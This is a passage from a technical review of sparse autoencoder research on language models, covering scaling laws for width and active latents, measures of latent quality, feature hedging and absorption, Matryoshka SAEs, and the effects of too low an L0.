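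The main analysis covers the curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions. For manifolds with fewer dimensions, 32 active latents are enough to cover all the flat directions and all the directions in which the manifold can bend to second order. A six-dimensional manifold has 6 flat directions and at most 21 bending directions, or 27 in total, while a seven-dimensional one can have 35 in total.

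| Share of variation explained | By intrinsic dimension alone | By curvature alone | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error falls with width | 82% | 9% | 90% |
| Error left at a width of 4,096 | 23% | 51% | 76% |

The effect of intrinsic dimension on the rate makes sense if an SAE covers the surface with small, nearly flat patches. Halving the diameter of the patches requires 128 times as many in seven dimensions and 65,536 times as many in sixteen. On the flat manifolds the error was below 0.00002, as expected when 32 latents only have to span 16 dimensions.

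This experiment shows that curvature can leave a substantial error even when the data contain no noise. It doesn't show that the error would persist at every width, since 4,096 latents is far from the limit. In an appendix, Zaher and colleagues argue that the error would remain even with infinitely many latents. That can't be right for an unrestricted dictionary, which could include a latent pointing at every activation. They conclude more carefully that curvature leaves an error that extra width reduces only slowly over the widths that people can train.

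The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues measured, which width hardly reduces, partly fits this picture. It shrank as L0 rose, just as OpenAI's floor falls with k. Choosing the active latents with a slower, more thorough search reduced it only slightly, so a weak encoder isn't the main cause. Large SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones. But when Engels and colleagues extrapolated the total error at layer 20 of the 9B model, it levelled off above the nonlinear part. Some of the apparent floor was therefore error that a linear map could predict, which curvature doesn't obviously explain. Their work and the 2026 refit both used Gemma Scope, so they aren't independent evidence.

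Curvature within individual features could have a different effect. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports that ReLU SAEs trained on points around a circle kept lowering their loss by using more latents, each covering a shorter arc, and the loss levelled off only after dozens of latents. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold of this kind and every other feature was a single direction, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. In this model, the manifold makes the error fall slowly as a power law rather than reach a floor.

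It's unclear whether SAEs trained on real models divide a manifold's surface among many latents. When the points on the manifold also varied in distance from the origin, as they would if a feature could vary in strength, the SAEs didn't divide up the surface and the loss levelled off early. If real features are like this, common manifolds would take up few latents and leave the rest for other features.

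### One budget for all the layers of Qwen3-8B

The most recent test uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, whereas a cross-layer transcoder reads the input to each of a model's feed-forward blocks and predicts the blocks' outputs. A latent at one layer can help predict the output of that layer and every later one. Researchers use these transcoders to trace how a model computes an answer across many layers.

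Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained such networks on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers (*Cross-Layer TopK*, November 2026). When they kept an average of 10 active latents per layer and varied the width from 8,192 to 32,768 latents per layer, the error fell as n^−0.16. When they fixed the width at 32,768 and varied k from 5 to 20 per layer, the error fell as k^−0.13. Doubling the width therefore reduces the error by about 11%, and doubling k by about 9%.

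Over the same values of n and k, total error in the GPT-4 formula falls as n^−0.07 and k^−0.14. The exponent for k is nearly the same on Qwen, but the exponent for width is about twice as large. The comparison is rough, partly because these values of k are below the range OpenAI fitted and partly because k means something different here. Latents from earlier layers help reconstruct later ones, so with 10 active latents at every layer, an average layer could draw on about 185. With k = 185, the GPT-4 formula's exponent for width rises to about 0.14, close to the Qwen result. The two experiments are therefore compatible, but they agree on width only if k includes the latents from earlier layers.

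The Qwen runs can't show whether width helps more at larger k, because Zhuo and colleagues varied n and k one at a time. Their two sweeps cross at n = 32,768 and k = 10, where the error is 27.1%. If n and k act independently, the error with 8,192 latents and k = 20 should be about 30.9%. With an interaction as strong as the one in GPT-4's reducible error, it should be about 32.2%. Training a network with those settings would help to decide between the two predictions. The sweeps also can't show whether the error has a floor, because a fourfold range of widths is too narrow.

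The same experiments are also relevant to whether every layer should have the same k. Under ordinary TopK with 10 latents at each layer, the error was between 5% and 12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last layer. Gemma's reconstruction error also peaks in the middle of the network. Cross-Layer TopK keeps the total at 360 latents per token but selects them from all layers together, ranking latents by the size of their total contribution to the outputs.

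During training, the active latents shifted towards the middle layers. Most of layers 10 to 22 received between 12 and 14, with a peak of 14.4 at layer 16, while the last layer received 0.9. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of latents a layer received correlated at 0.85 with its error under the fixed budget. Early layers received more than their low error would suggest (13.8 in layer 3), probably because their latents can contribute to every later layer. A JumpReLU version, which can also move latents between layers, peaked at the same layer but varied more, from 1.4 to 28.5 latents per layer.

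The shared budget lowered the average error from 27.6% to 27.1%. By the fitted power law in k, the same reduction would take about 17% more active latents. The error fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in layers 15 to 19 but rose in the last nine layers, by up to 2.2 points. In tests on 100 prompts, the share of influence on the model's prediction that passed only through latents, and not through reconstruction errors, rose from 0.577 to 0.617.

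## How width and active latents changed the quality of GPT-2 latents

The joint scaling law and the attempts to refit it are all about reconstruction error. In the second half of their paper, Gao and colleagues ask whether the latents themselves get better. They trained TopK SAEs at many combinations of n and k on GPT-2 small, using activations from three quarters of the way through the network, and scored them on four other measures. More width helped on all four, but increasing k pulled them in different directions:

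| Measure | Effect of a larger n | Effect of a larger k |
|---|---|---|
| How well the model predicts text from the reconstruction | Generally better | Better |
| How well a single latent predicts a labelled concept | Generally better | Better, then worse |
| How well simple token patterns predict when a latent fires | Generally better | Worse |
| How few output scores change when a latent is removed | Generally better | Better, then worse at k = 512 |

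### Predicting text from the reconstruction

An SAE with low error can still lose the part of an activation that matters for the model's predictions. To check for this, Gao and colleagues ran the language model on ordinary text, replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and measured how much worse the next-token predictions became. When they held k fixed and varied only the width, this drop in prediction quality followed a clean power law in the normalised MSE, so the lower error of wider SAEs did lead to better predictions.

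Low normalised error doesn't always mean little harm to the model's predictions. The first token of a text has unusually low normalised error, but reconstructing it does more harm than reconstructing later tokens. This may be because attention at later tokens depends on the first token's activation, which has a very large norm.

An SAE's measured quality also depends heavily on the baseline. Earlier work compared the damage from using the SAE's reconstruction with the damage from setting the activation to zero, which is so destructive that even a poor SAE would get a high score. On that scale, OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. With the SAE's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

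### Finding known concepts with single latents

If an SAE has found the model's features, some of its latents should match concepts that people already know about. Gao and colleagues collected 61 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks include identifying the language of a text, the sentiment of a product review, the topic of a news story, a person's occupation, and whether a phrase such as "living room" is present. For each task, they fitted a small classifier, called a probe, to every latent separately and kept the best one:

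$$\min_{i,w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) - (1-y)\log\big(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b)\big)\big]$$

Here y is the label (0 or 1), z_i is the value of latent i, w and b are the probe's two fitted numbers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The final score is the average loss over the tasks, so lower is better. On a task with equal numbers of each label, an uninformative latent scores 0.693. Probes on the individual coordinates of GPT-4's activations averaged 0.600, and OpenAI's SAEs scored lower.

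On GPT-2 small, the probe scores improved as k rose and then got worse, with poor results at k = 512. The probes use the latents' values before TopK sets most of them to zero, so k can affect the scores only through the directions the SAE learned in training. The results are therefore good evidence that k changes what an SAE learns.

The benefit of width is harder to interpret. A wider SAE has more latents to choose from, so its best latent for each task would probably improve somewhat even if its latents were no better on average. Gao and colleagues also describe the measure as quite noisy, and it assumes that the model represents each of the 61 concepts as a single feature. Training length matters too, since good latents for these tasks only began to develop in the SAE with 16 million latents after about 10 billion tokens. Later researchers have used similar probes to look for the best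 L0 in larger models.

### Explaining latents with token patterns

People often judge a latent by reading text on which it fires. This can be misleading, because an explanation may fit every example and still be much too broad. One earlier project found a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on *stop*" scored highly, even though the unit doesn't fire on most uses of the word. The problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

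Gao and colleagues therefore measured both precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted firings that happen, and recall is the share of actual firings that the explanation predicts. Measuring precision with GPT-4 explanations would have been extremely expensive, so they used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a cheaper method that describes a latent as a set of short token patterns.

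N2G starts with up to 16 pieces of text on which the latent fires. It shortens each one from the left to find the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with a padding token, and marks a position as a wildcard if the latent still fires. It also adds padding at the start to test whether the latent depends on the absolute position of the text. A separate sample of up to 16 firings is used to measure recall.

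The precision and recall of the explanations vary widely between latents. The explanation for a latent that fires on words about pranks and puns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. The explanation for another, which fires on certain strings of digits and letters, had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

On average, latents were easiest to explain in SAEs with a large n and a small k. The main exception was the SAE with n = 2,048 and k = 512, which also scored well. Its average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens, and many fire far more often. For a latent that fires on almost every token, the uninformative prediction "always fires" has high precision and perfect recall.

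Another test avoids this loophole by using each latent's predicted size as well as whether it fires. Gao and colleagues replaced every latent with the value its N2G explanation predicted, decoded the result, and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the reconstruction. Larger and sparser SAEs again did best. The best of them predicted text better than a bigram model, which uses only the previous token, but the explanations still missed most of what the original SAEs could reconstruct.

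N2G can only capture simple patterns, so it scores a latent poorly if the latent responds to a topic or tone, even one a person could easily name. The advantage of small k could partly reflect this limitation. OpenAI also computed a separate explanation score for 400 random latents from each SAE, but found it hard to see trends in the results.

Later work with a more flexible method also supports the advantage of small k. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and scored their latents with an automated test based on written explanations. For both TopK and BatchTopK, latents were less interpretable when the SAE was trained at k = 128 than at k = 32.

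### Removing a latent

The last measure concerns a latent's effect on the model's output, rather than the token patterns that make it fire. It is based on the hypothesis that a natural feature should affect only a small part of the output, just as it should be active on only a few tokens.

For each active latent, Gao and colleagues removed it from the activation and recorded how the model's logits changed. Logits are the scores a model gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. GPT-2 has about 50,000 of them at each position, and the measurement covers 16 positions. At each position they subtracted the median change, because shifting every logit by the same amount doesn't affect the probabilities. They then joined the changes into one long vector δ and computed

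$$\frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_1}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}\right)^2$$

where V is the number of logits per position and T is the number of positions. If m entries change by the same amount and the rest don't change at all, the squared ratio is exactly m. The score is therefore the effective share of logits that the latent affects. If the changes were random Gaussian noise, it would be about 64%.

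Removing a single coordinate of the activation gives a score of 60%, which is close to noise. SAE latents score between 10% and 14%, equivalent to about 5,000 to 7,000 vocabulary tokens at each position. Their effects are much narrower than those of a coordinate, but still cover far more than a few words.

The effects became sparser as k rose, until the trend reversed at k = 512. This isn't simply because each latent contributes less when more are active, since multiplying all the changes in δ by a constant leaves the score the same. Sparser effects aren't always better, though, because a feature for "this text is in French" ought to change thousands of logits and would score poorly on this measure.

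### No single best k

The best k depends on how latent quality is measured. A small k gives latents whose firing is easier to predict from nearby tokens, while a moderately larger k gives latents with narrower effects on the output. Gao and colleagues found a similar split between layers with n fixed at 32,768 and k at 32. Latents from early layers were easier to explain with token patterns, but those from later layers did better on the probes and had sparser effects. The measures seem to capture different properties, and a researcher could reasonably care about any of them.

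*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), which introduced the TopK rule, reported the same issue in autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. With k = 100, the units learned very local pieces of pen strokes. With k = 40 the strokes were longer, and with k = 10 the units became too global. The better k depended on how the features would be used. Those at k = 40 worked well for a simple linear classifier, while those at k = 100 were too primitive for that but could still be useful for pretraining a deeper network.

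Gao and colleagues' grid likewise shows that k changes what an SAE learns about a language model. It doesn't show that one k is correct, and they don't claim it does. Nobody knows the true features of GPT-2, so Gao and colleagues couldn't check whether the latents at any setting matched them.

### Dense latents at large k

At k = 512, results on both the probes and the removal effects get worse. Gao and colleagues link this to the shift described earlier, in which SAEs with a large k start to resemble principal component analysis and reuse the same directions on most tokens. A fixed set of 32 directions covers only 4% of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, but a fixed set of 512 covers two thirds of them and can compete with a dictionary whose latents each fire rarely.

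To detect such solutions, they averaged the firing rates of the 768 latents that fire most often and divided by L0, which gives a number proportional to those latents' share of all firing. That share would be about 2% in an SAE with 32,768 equally active latents and 100% in one that used only 768. By this measure, the shift begins at around k = 256 and is strongest at k = 512. The shift would explain why extra width helps so little at those values of k, since an SAE that relies on a fixed set of directions gains little from more directions that it rarely uses.

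A few dense latents appear at ordinary values of k too. Gao and colleagues repeatedly found the same ones in SAEs of different widths. One is active on about 40% of tokens and fires more strongly later in the text, while another is active on about 35% and fires more strongly near the start. Others respond to the first token or to repetitive sequences. Some of the densest latents also point in almost exactly the opposite direction to another latent. Gao and colleagues suspected that training had failed in these cases, leaving one latent to cancel unwanted activity in the other.

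*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a signal that varies in both directions along a line. To test whether dense latents come from the model or from the training method, Sun and colleagues started with an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents (those active on more than 10% of tokens) from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect, and neither did training for longer.

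Many of these latents also had recognisable roles. Some tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, some raised or lowered the scores of all tokens beginning with a certain letter, and one opposed pair closely tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token. Only some resembled principal components. Dense latents are therefore not a sign of failure by themselves. The case that something goes wrong at k = 512 rests on how many there are, together with the worse probe scores and the less sparse removal effects.

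### Changing k after training

No single k is best on every measure, so it would be convenient to train one SAE and choose k later. This would work if each extra latent, added in order of size, improved the reconstruction. But the reconstruction error of an ordinary TopK SAE rises once k goes well above its training value. This is the overfitting mentioned earlier, and it harms the model's text predictions less than it harms the reconstruction.

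Extra active latents can make a reconstruction worse. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). If each latent's value is the projection of the activation onto its direction, the values are 1.0 and 0.8. With k = 1, the reconstruction is perfect. With k = 2, the SAE adds 0.8 times the second direction and gets (1.64, 0.48), for a squared error of 0.64, because the second latent adds part of the activation that the first already reconstructed. Training at k = 1 would not correct this, since the two latents would never fire together.

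*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports the same problem in TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2, a vision model, and attributes it to a decoder that specialises in sums of exactly k directions. It proposes an alternative, based on the classical matching pursuit algorithm, that picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. With this method, an extra latent can never increase the error. In the example, nothing would remain after the first latent, so the second would add nothing.

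OpenAI's own remedy, Multi-TopK, keeps the ordinary encoder and changes only the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = \mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

An SAE intended for k = 32 would therefore also learn to reconstruct with 128 latents, with a lower weight on that part of the loss. This stopped the error from rising at any larger k, though the SAE did slightly worse at the original k than one trained only on that k. It also allowed a fixed threshold to replace TopK after training without raising the error, so that the number of active latents varied between tokens. For an ordinary TopK SAE, a threshold did worse than TopK whenever it let through more latents than the SAE was trained with.

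Balagansky and colleagues extended this idea by averaging the error over every k from 1 to 128. They trained one such SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared it with TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at k = 32, 64 and 128. The single SAE matched or beat all of them on reconstruction. Averaging over only every eighth k worked just as well.

Its latents were also almost as interpretable at k = 128 as at k = 32, unlike those of the ordinary SAEs. The drop in interpretability at larger k may therefore come partly from training at a single k, not only from the number of latents that fire. This evidence comes only from one language model and an automated score.

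## What happens when the dictionary is too narrow

GPT-2's true features are unknown, but researchers choose the features in toy data, so they can compare them with what an SAE learns. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) did this in *Feature Hedging* for SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. They found that an SAE blends pieces of the missing features into its latents when those features are correlated with ones it has learned, which they called feature hedging. Ideally, the SAE would learn some of the features and ignore the rest.

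They argue that almost every SAE trained on a language model is in the same position, because even very wide SAEs seem to miss features and nearly every feature correlates with some others.

### One latent, two features

The simplest case has two features, f₁ and f₂, with perpendicular directions of length one in a 50-dimensional space. Each is either on or off, and the activation is the sum of whichever are on. The SAE has a single latent. Since f₁ is on 25% of the time, more often than f₂ in every version, the latent should learn f₁ and nothing else. Chanin and colleagues varied how often f₂ accompanies f₁:

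| Relation between the features | Chance of f₂ when f₁ is on | Chance of f₂ when f₁ is off | What the latent learned | Does a stronger L1 penalty remove the mixing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | f₁ only | There is none to remove |
| Parent (f₁) and child (f₂) | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ plus some f₂ | No |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | f₁ plus some f₂ | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
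| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | f₁ minus some f₂ | No |

A short calculation gives the right sign in every row. Suppose the latent fires with a value of 1 exactly when f₁ is on. Squared error is lowest if the SAE outputs the average amount of f₂ in each situation. When f₁ is off, only the decoder's offset can supply that amount. When f₁ is on, the latent has to make up the difference, so its decoder direction becomes f₁ + c f₂, where

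$$c = P(f_2 \mid f_1 \text{ on}) - P(f_2 \mid f_1 \text{ off})$$

From top to bottom, c is 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The calculation also explains why, in the independent case, the offset learned f₂ at a strength of 0.2, the probability that f₂ is on, even though the latent was clean. The offset acts like a latent that is always active, so it can hedge too.

The L1 penalty helps only where mixing makes the latent fire more. A child never appears without its parent, so including some of the child in the parent's latent doesn't make that latent fire on any new inputs. A negative component can't add firings either. But in the positively correlated case, f₂ sometimes appears alone and activates a latent that contains part of it. The mixing persisted with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and disappeared with 0.1. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no such penalty.

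When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered both features exactly in the positively correlated and anti-correlated cases, even with the low penalty. The missing latent had therefore caused the mixing in those cases. A second latent doesn't fix the parent-and-child case, which has a different problem, described below.

### Why mixing lowers the error

The parent-child case is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose the parent is on alone with probability 0.3 and together with the child with probability 0.1, and the activation is otherwise zero. The SAE is tied, meaning it encodes and decodes with the same direction, and it has no offsets. The latent's direction is cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂, where θ is its tilt from the parent direction f₁ towards the child direction f₂.

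A tied SAE with one latent reconstructs an activation as its projection onto that direction, so the squared error is the activation's squared length minus the square of the projection. When the parent is on alone, this is 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ. When both are on, it is 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 − sin 2θ. The average loss is

$$L(\theta) = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives tan 2θ = 2/3, or a tilt of about 17 degrees.

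| Latent direction | Error, parent alone | Error, both on | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Parent plus 0.30 of the child | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |
| Equal parts of both | 0.50 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Child only | 1 | 1 | 0.400 |

The latent with the lowest loss has a loss 30% lower than the correct one. When a latent tilts slightly toward the child, the error added when only the parent is on grows with the square of the tilt, while the error removed when both are on grows in direct proportion to the tilt. Some tilt therefore always lowers the loss, however rare the child is.

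Chanin and colleagues plotted loss curves for these probabilities, and the minimum is in the same place. Adding an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 made no visible difference. According to the formula, the penalty moves the minimum about 0.2 degrees away from the parent. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the child usually accompanies the parent, the best latent contains 0.85 of the child for each unit of the parent, and it would be hard to say which of the two features it represents.

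### Measuring hedging in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues had no known features to compare with Gemma's latents, so they looked for a side effect of hedging. If an SAE gains a latent for a feature it was missing, an old latent that contained part of that feature should lose that part, and its decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction.

They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained it on another 250 million. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same additional tokens, so that extra training couldn't explain the difference. For each of the n original latents, let δᵢ be the difference between its decoder directions in the two SAEs. The hedging degree is

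$$h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i \rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i \rVert\Big)$$

P_new projects onto the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions, and P_rand projects onto the space spanned by 64 random ones. The second term corrects for the fact that any change will partly line up with the new directions by chance. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 64 random directions capture about a sixth of the length of a typical change. A value of h above zero means the old latents moved along the new directions more than chance would predict.

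At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, across widths from 128 to 65,536, the hedging degree h was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, and it never reached zero. The layer made little difference. BatchTopK SAEs had a higher hedging degree than L1 SAEs, possibly because the L1 penalty removes some of the mixing between positively correlated features. But the L1 SAEs also had about 50 active latents per token and the BatchTopK SAEs 25, so the difference may not be due to the SAE type alone.

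One case study added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on links to stylesheets in HTML code. The original latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in links to stylesheets and other files. This is the parent-child pattern from the toy model, though it is only one example.

The hedging degree, h, can only detect mixing with features that the new latents learn. Adding 64 latents to an SAE with 128 makes it 50% wider, and the new latents probably learn common features that overlap with many of the old ones. Adding 64 to an SAE with 65,536 makes it only 0.1% wider, and most old latents may be unrelated to any of the new ones. Some of the steep fall in h could therefore come from the design of the measure. h also depends on how many latents are added. In an SAE with 8,192 latents, it kept rising up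 to about 250 added latents. The measure is useful for comparing similar SAEs, but it doesn't quantify how much of a latent is wrong.

The hedging degree is even less informative about L0. Chanin and colleagues varied L0 from about 5 to 200 at a width of 8,192. Very low values raised the hedging degree of BatchTopK SAEs, but only slightly compared with the effect of width. L0 may affect mixing more than this result suggests, because the extended SAE and its copy have the same k. If a small k makes both of them mix features in the same way, the mixing cancels out when one decoder is subtracted from the other. The measure captures only the mixing that extra width relieves, so it could miss much of the mixing caused by a shortage of active latents.

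Later toy experiments suggest that hedging and the mixing caused by too low an L0 are separate problems. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on data with 50 features. They reasoned that an SAE this narrow should learn the 25 most common features, so they took the correct L0 to be the average number of those features active at once. Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of the other 25 features, as expected from hedging. Setting L0 too low caused additional mixing.

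### Absorption gets worse with width

The obvious remedy for hedging is a wider dictionary, but greater width makes feature absorption worse. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this fault in *A is for Absorption*. It affects parent and child features when the SAE has a latent for each.

Suppose the parent feature is "starts with S" and the child feature is the word "short". The clean solution uses two latents for "short", each with a value of 1. The SAE can produce the same reconstruction with one latent whose decoder direction combines the two features, with a value of about 1.41. L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty falls by 29%, with no increase in error. The "starts with S" latent must then be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would include that feature twice. TopK has no sparsity penalty, but training still favors the combined latent because using one fewer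 latent for "short" lets another activate.

In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's direction overlapped only a fifth as much with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction.

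A person reading examples where the main latent fires would not notice the gap. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect, for example, deceptive behaviour.

Hedging mixes part of the child feature into both the encoder and the decoder of the parent's latent, whereas absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction correct but gives its encoder a negative component of the child, which switches the latent off when the child is active. The hedging degree therefore uses only decoder directions.

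*A is for Absorption* measured how common absorption is using the first letters of words. For each letter, the researchers trained a probe on the model's activations and found the SAE's main latents for that letter. They then counted the words that the probe classified correctly but on which the main latents did not activate and a single other latent supplied the letter information instead. As a share of all the words the probe classified correctly, this count was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. It is probably an underestimate, because it ignores cases where the main latent activates weakly or several latents supply the information together.

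In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained seven kinds of SAE with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption also increased with width in all seven, though only slightly in the nested kind described below. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent for that name fired instead.

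Widening the dictionary therefore replaces hedging with absorption when features form a hierarchy. If the features are merely correlated, the extra width removes hedging without causing absorption, at least in the toy model, but only once each feature has its own latent.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are an attempt to get the detail of a wide dictionary without the absorption. Bussmann and colleagues chose a series of increasing sizes, such as 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. During training, the SAE has to reconstruct each activation five times, first with only its first 2,048 latents, then with its first 6,144, and so on. The loss adds up the errors:

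$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here 𝓜 is the set of sizes and x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The actual loss also has a small term to prevent dead latents. After training, researchers can use the full dictionary as they would any other SAE's.

The toy features show why this discourages absorption. Suppose the parent's latent is in the smallest dictionary and the child's latent is not. Absorption would keep the parent latent silent when both features are on, so the smallest dictionary would output nothing and have a squared error of 2. If the parent latent fires instead, the error is 1.

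At an average of 40 active latents on Gemma 2 2B, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent for each first letter, while the ordinary SAE spread the same information over about three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70% compared with 72%), so it would have ranked slightly lower on reconstruction error alone. It also took about 50% longer to train.

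Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of their eight measures, especially with 40 to 200 active latents. With more than 200, they were often no better than other SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that they also do well at recovering known features in synthetic data. Google uses the design in Gemma Scope 2, its SAEs for the Gemma 3 models (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026).

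It's less clear that the early latents in such SAEs are more general, as they are designed to be. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) tested this in Gemma Scope 2 with several criteria for judging summaries. If early latents are more general, different criteria should share more early latents than later ones. The results gave little support for this, but the test was coarse because Google hasn't published where one nested dictionary ends and the next begins.

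### Balancing the two faults

The smallest nested dictionary is a narrow SAE, so we would expect it to hedge. In the toy example, a parent latent that fires when both features are on gives the smallest dictionary an error of 1. Tilting that latent 17 degrees towards the child lowers the error to 0.45, so the loss that prevents absorption is also lower when the parent latent mixes in the child feature. The smallest dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues used had 2,048 latents, which is still within the range where the hedging degree was high.

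Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso proposed giving each dictionary's error its own weight, β_m:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

This is a standard Matryoshka SAE when every weight is 1, and an ordinary SAE when only the full dictionary's weight is nonzero. Hedging adds a positive component of the child to the parent's encoder and absorption adds a negative one, so some intermediate weight might make them cancel.

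One experiment used a parent feature with three children, each on 15% of the time when the parent was on. The small dictionary contained only the parent's latent. When the small dictionary's error dominated the loss, this latent hedged. When that error had zero weight, the children's latents absorbed the parent feature. With a weight of 0.25, all four latents were nearly perfect. However, the SAE began training at the correct solution, so the experiment shows only that training roughly preserves this solution, not that training would find it from a random start.

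The balance is also harder to strike when some children are more common than others. With children that accompanied the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, no single weight worked for all three. At the best compromise, 0.17, the parent's latent contained a little of the most common child, while the rarest child's latent absorbed a little of the parent. A language model presumably has parents with thousands of children of very different frequencies.

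On Gemma 2 2B, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with k = 40 and nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The largest had a weight of 1, and each smaller one had the weight of the next larger one times a fixed multiplier. They trained ten SAEs for each multiplier. A multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the smallest dictionary a weight of 0.32, did better than both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka SAE on three measures:

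- how well a single latent predicts a labelled concept
- how few latents share a first letter
- how selectively removing a concept's latents harms the probe for that concept and not the probes for others

Absorption also stayed low, but higher multipliers scored better on a closely related test. This test measures whether removing a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as using gender to predict a person's profession. Chanin and colleagues expected its results to match those of the selective removal test and couldn't fully explain why they didn't. None of these scores measures hedging directly, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that the new weights reduced it. Chanin and colleagues suggest that learning a separate weight for each latent might work better, but left that to future work.

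## What happens when too few latents may fire

A feature can have its own latent and still be missing from a reconstruction. If an activation contains eleven features and k is 5, at least six of their latents can't fire, however wide the dictionary is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (August 2025; ICML 2026) studied this shortage in toy models where the SAE has exactly one latent per feature. This rules out hedging from narrow width, so the wrong L0 is the only problem.

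As in the hedging experiments, the features have perpendicular directions, and the researchers choose how often each one is on and how it correlates with the others, so they know the true L0, the average number of features on at once. They can also build a ground-truth SAE, whose encoder and decoder directions are the feature directions, and compare it with the SAEs they train. Most of the trained SAEs use BatchTopK, which allows a fractional L0.

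### A small shortfall with five features

The smallest model has five features in a 20-dimensional space. Each is on 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, f₀, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other.

An SAE trained at L0 = 2 learned all five features exactly. For L0 = 1.8, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the ground-truth SAE to rule out poor initialization as the cause of any errors. Training still moved the latents away from the correct solution. The latents for f₁ to f₄ each gained a positive component of f₀ but no component of one another. When the correlation with f₀ was −0.4 instead, they gained a negative component of f₀.

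At L0 = 1.8, mixing increased with the strength of the correlation, which ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and had the same sign as the correlation. There was no mixing at zero correlation. Mixing also increased as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, a shortfall of just 15%, the latents were so deformed that it was hard to match them to features. The pattern was the same when the features overlapped slightly, as they would in superposition, but the researchers used L0 = 1.9 for this test because 1.8 damaged the SAE too much to analyse.

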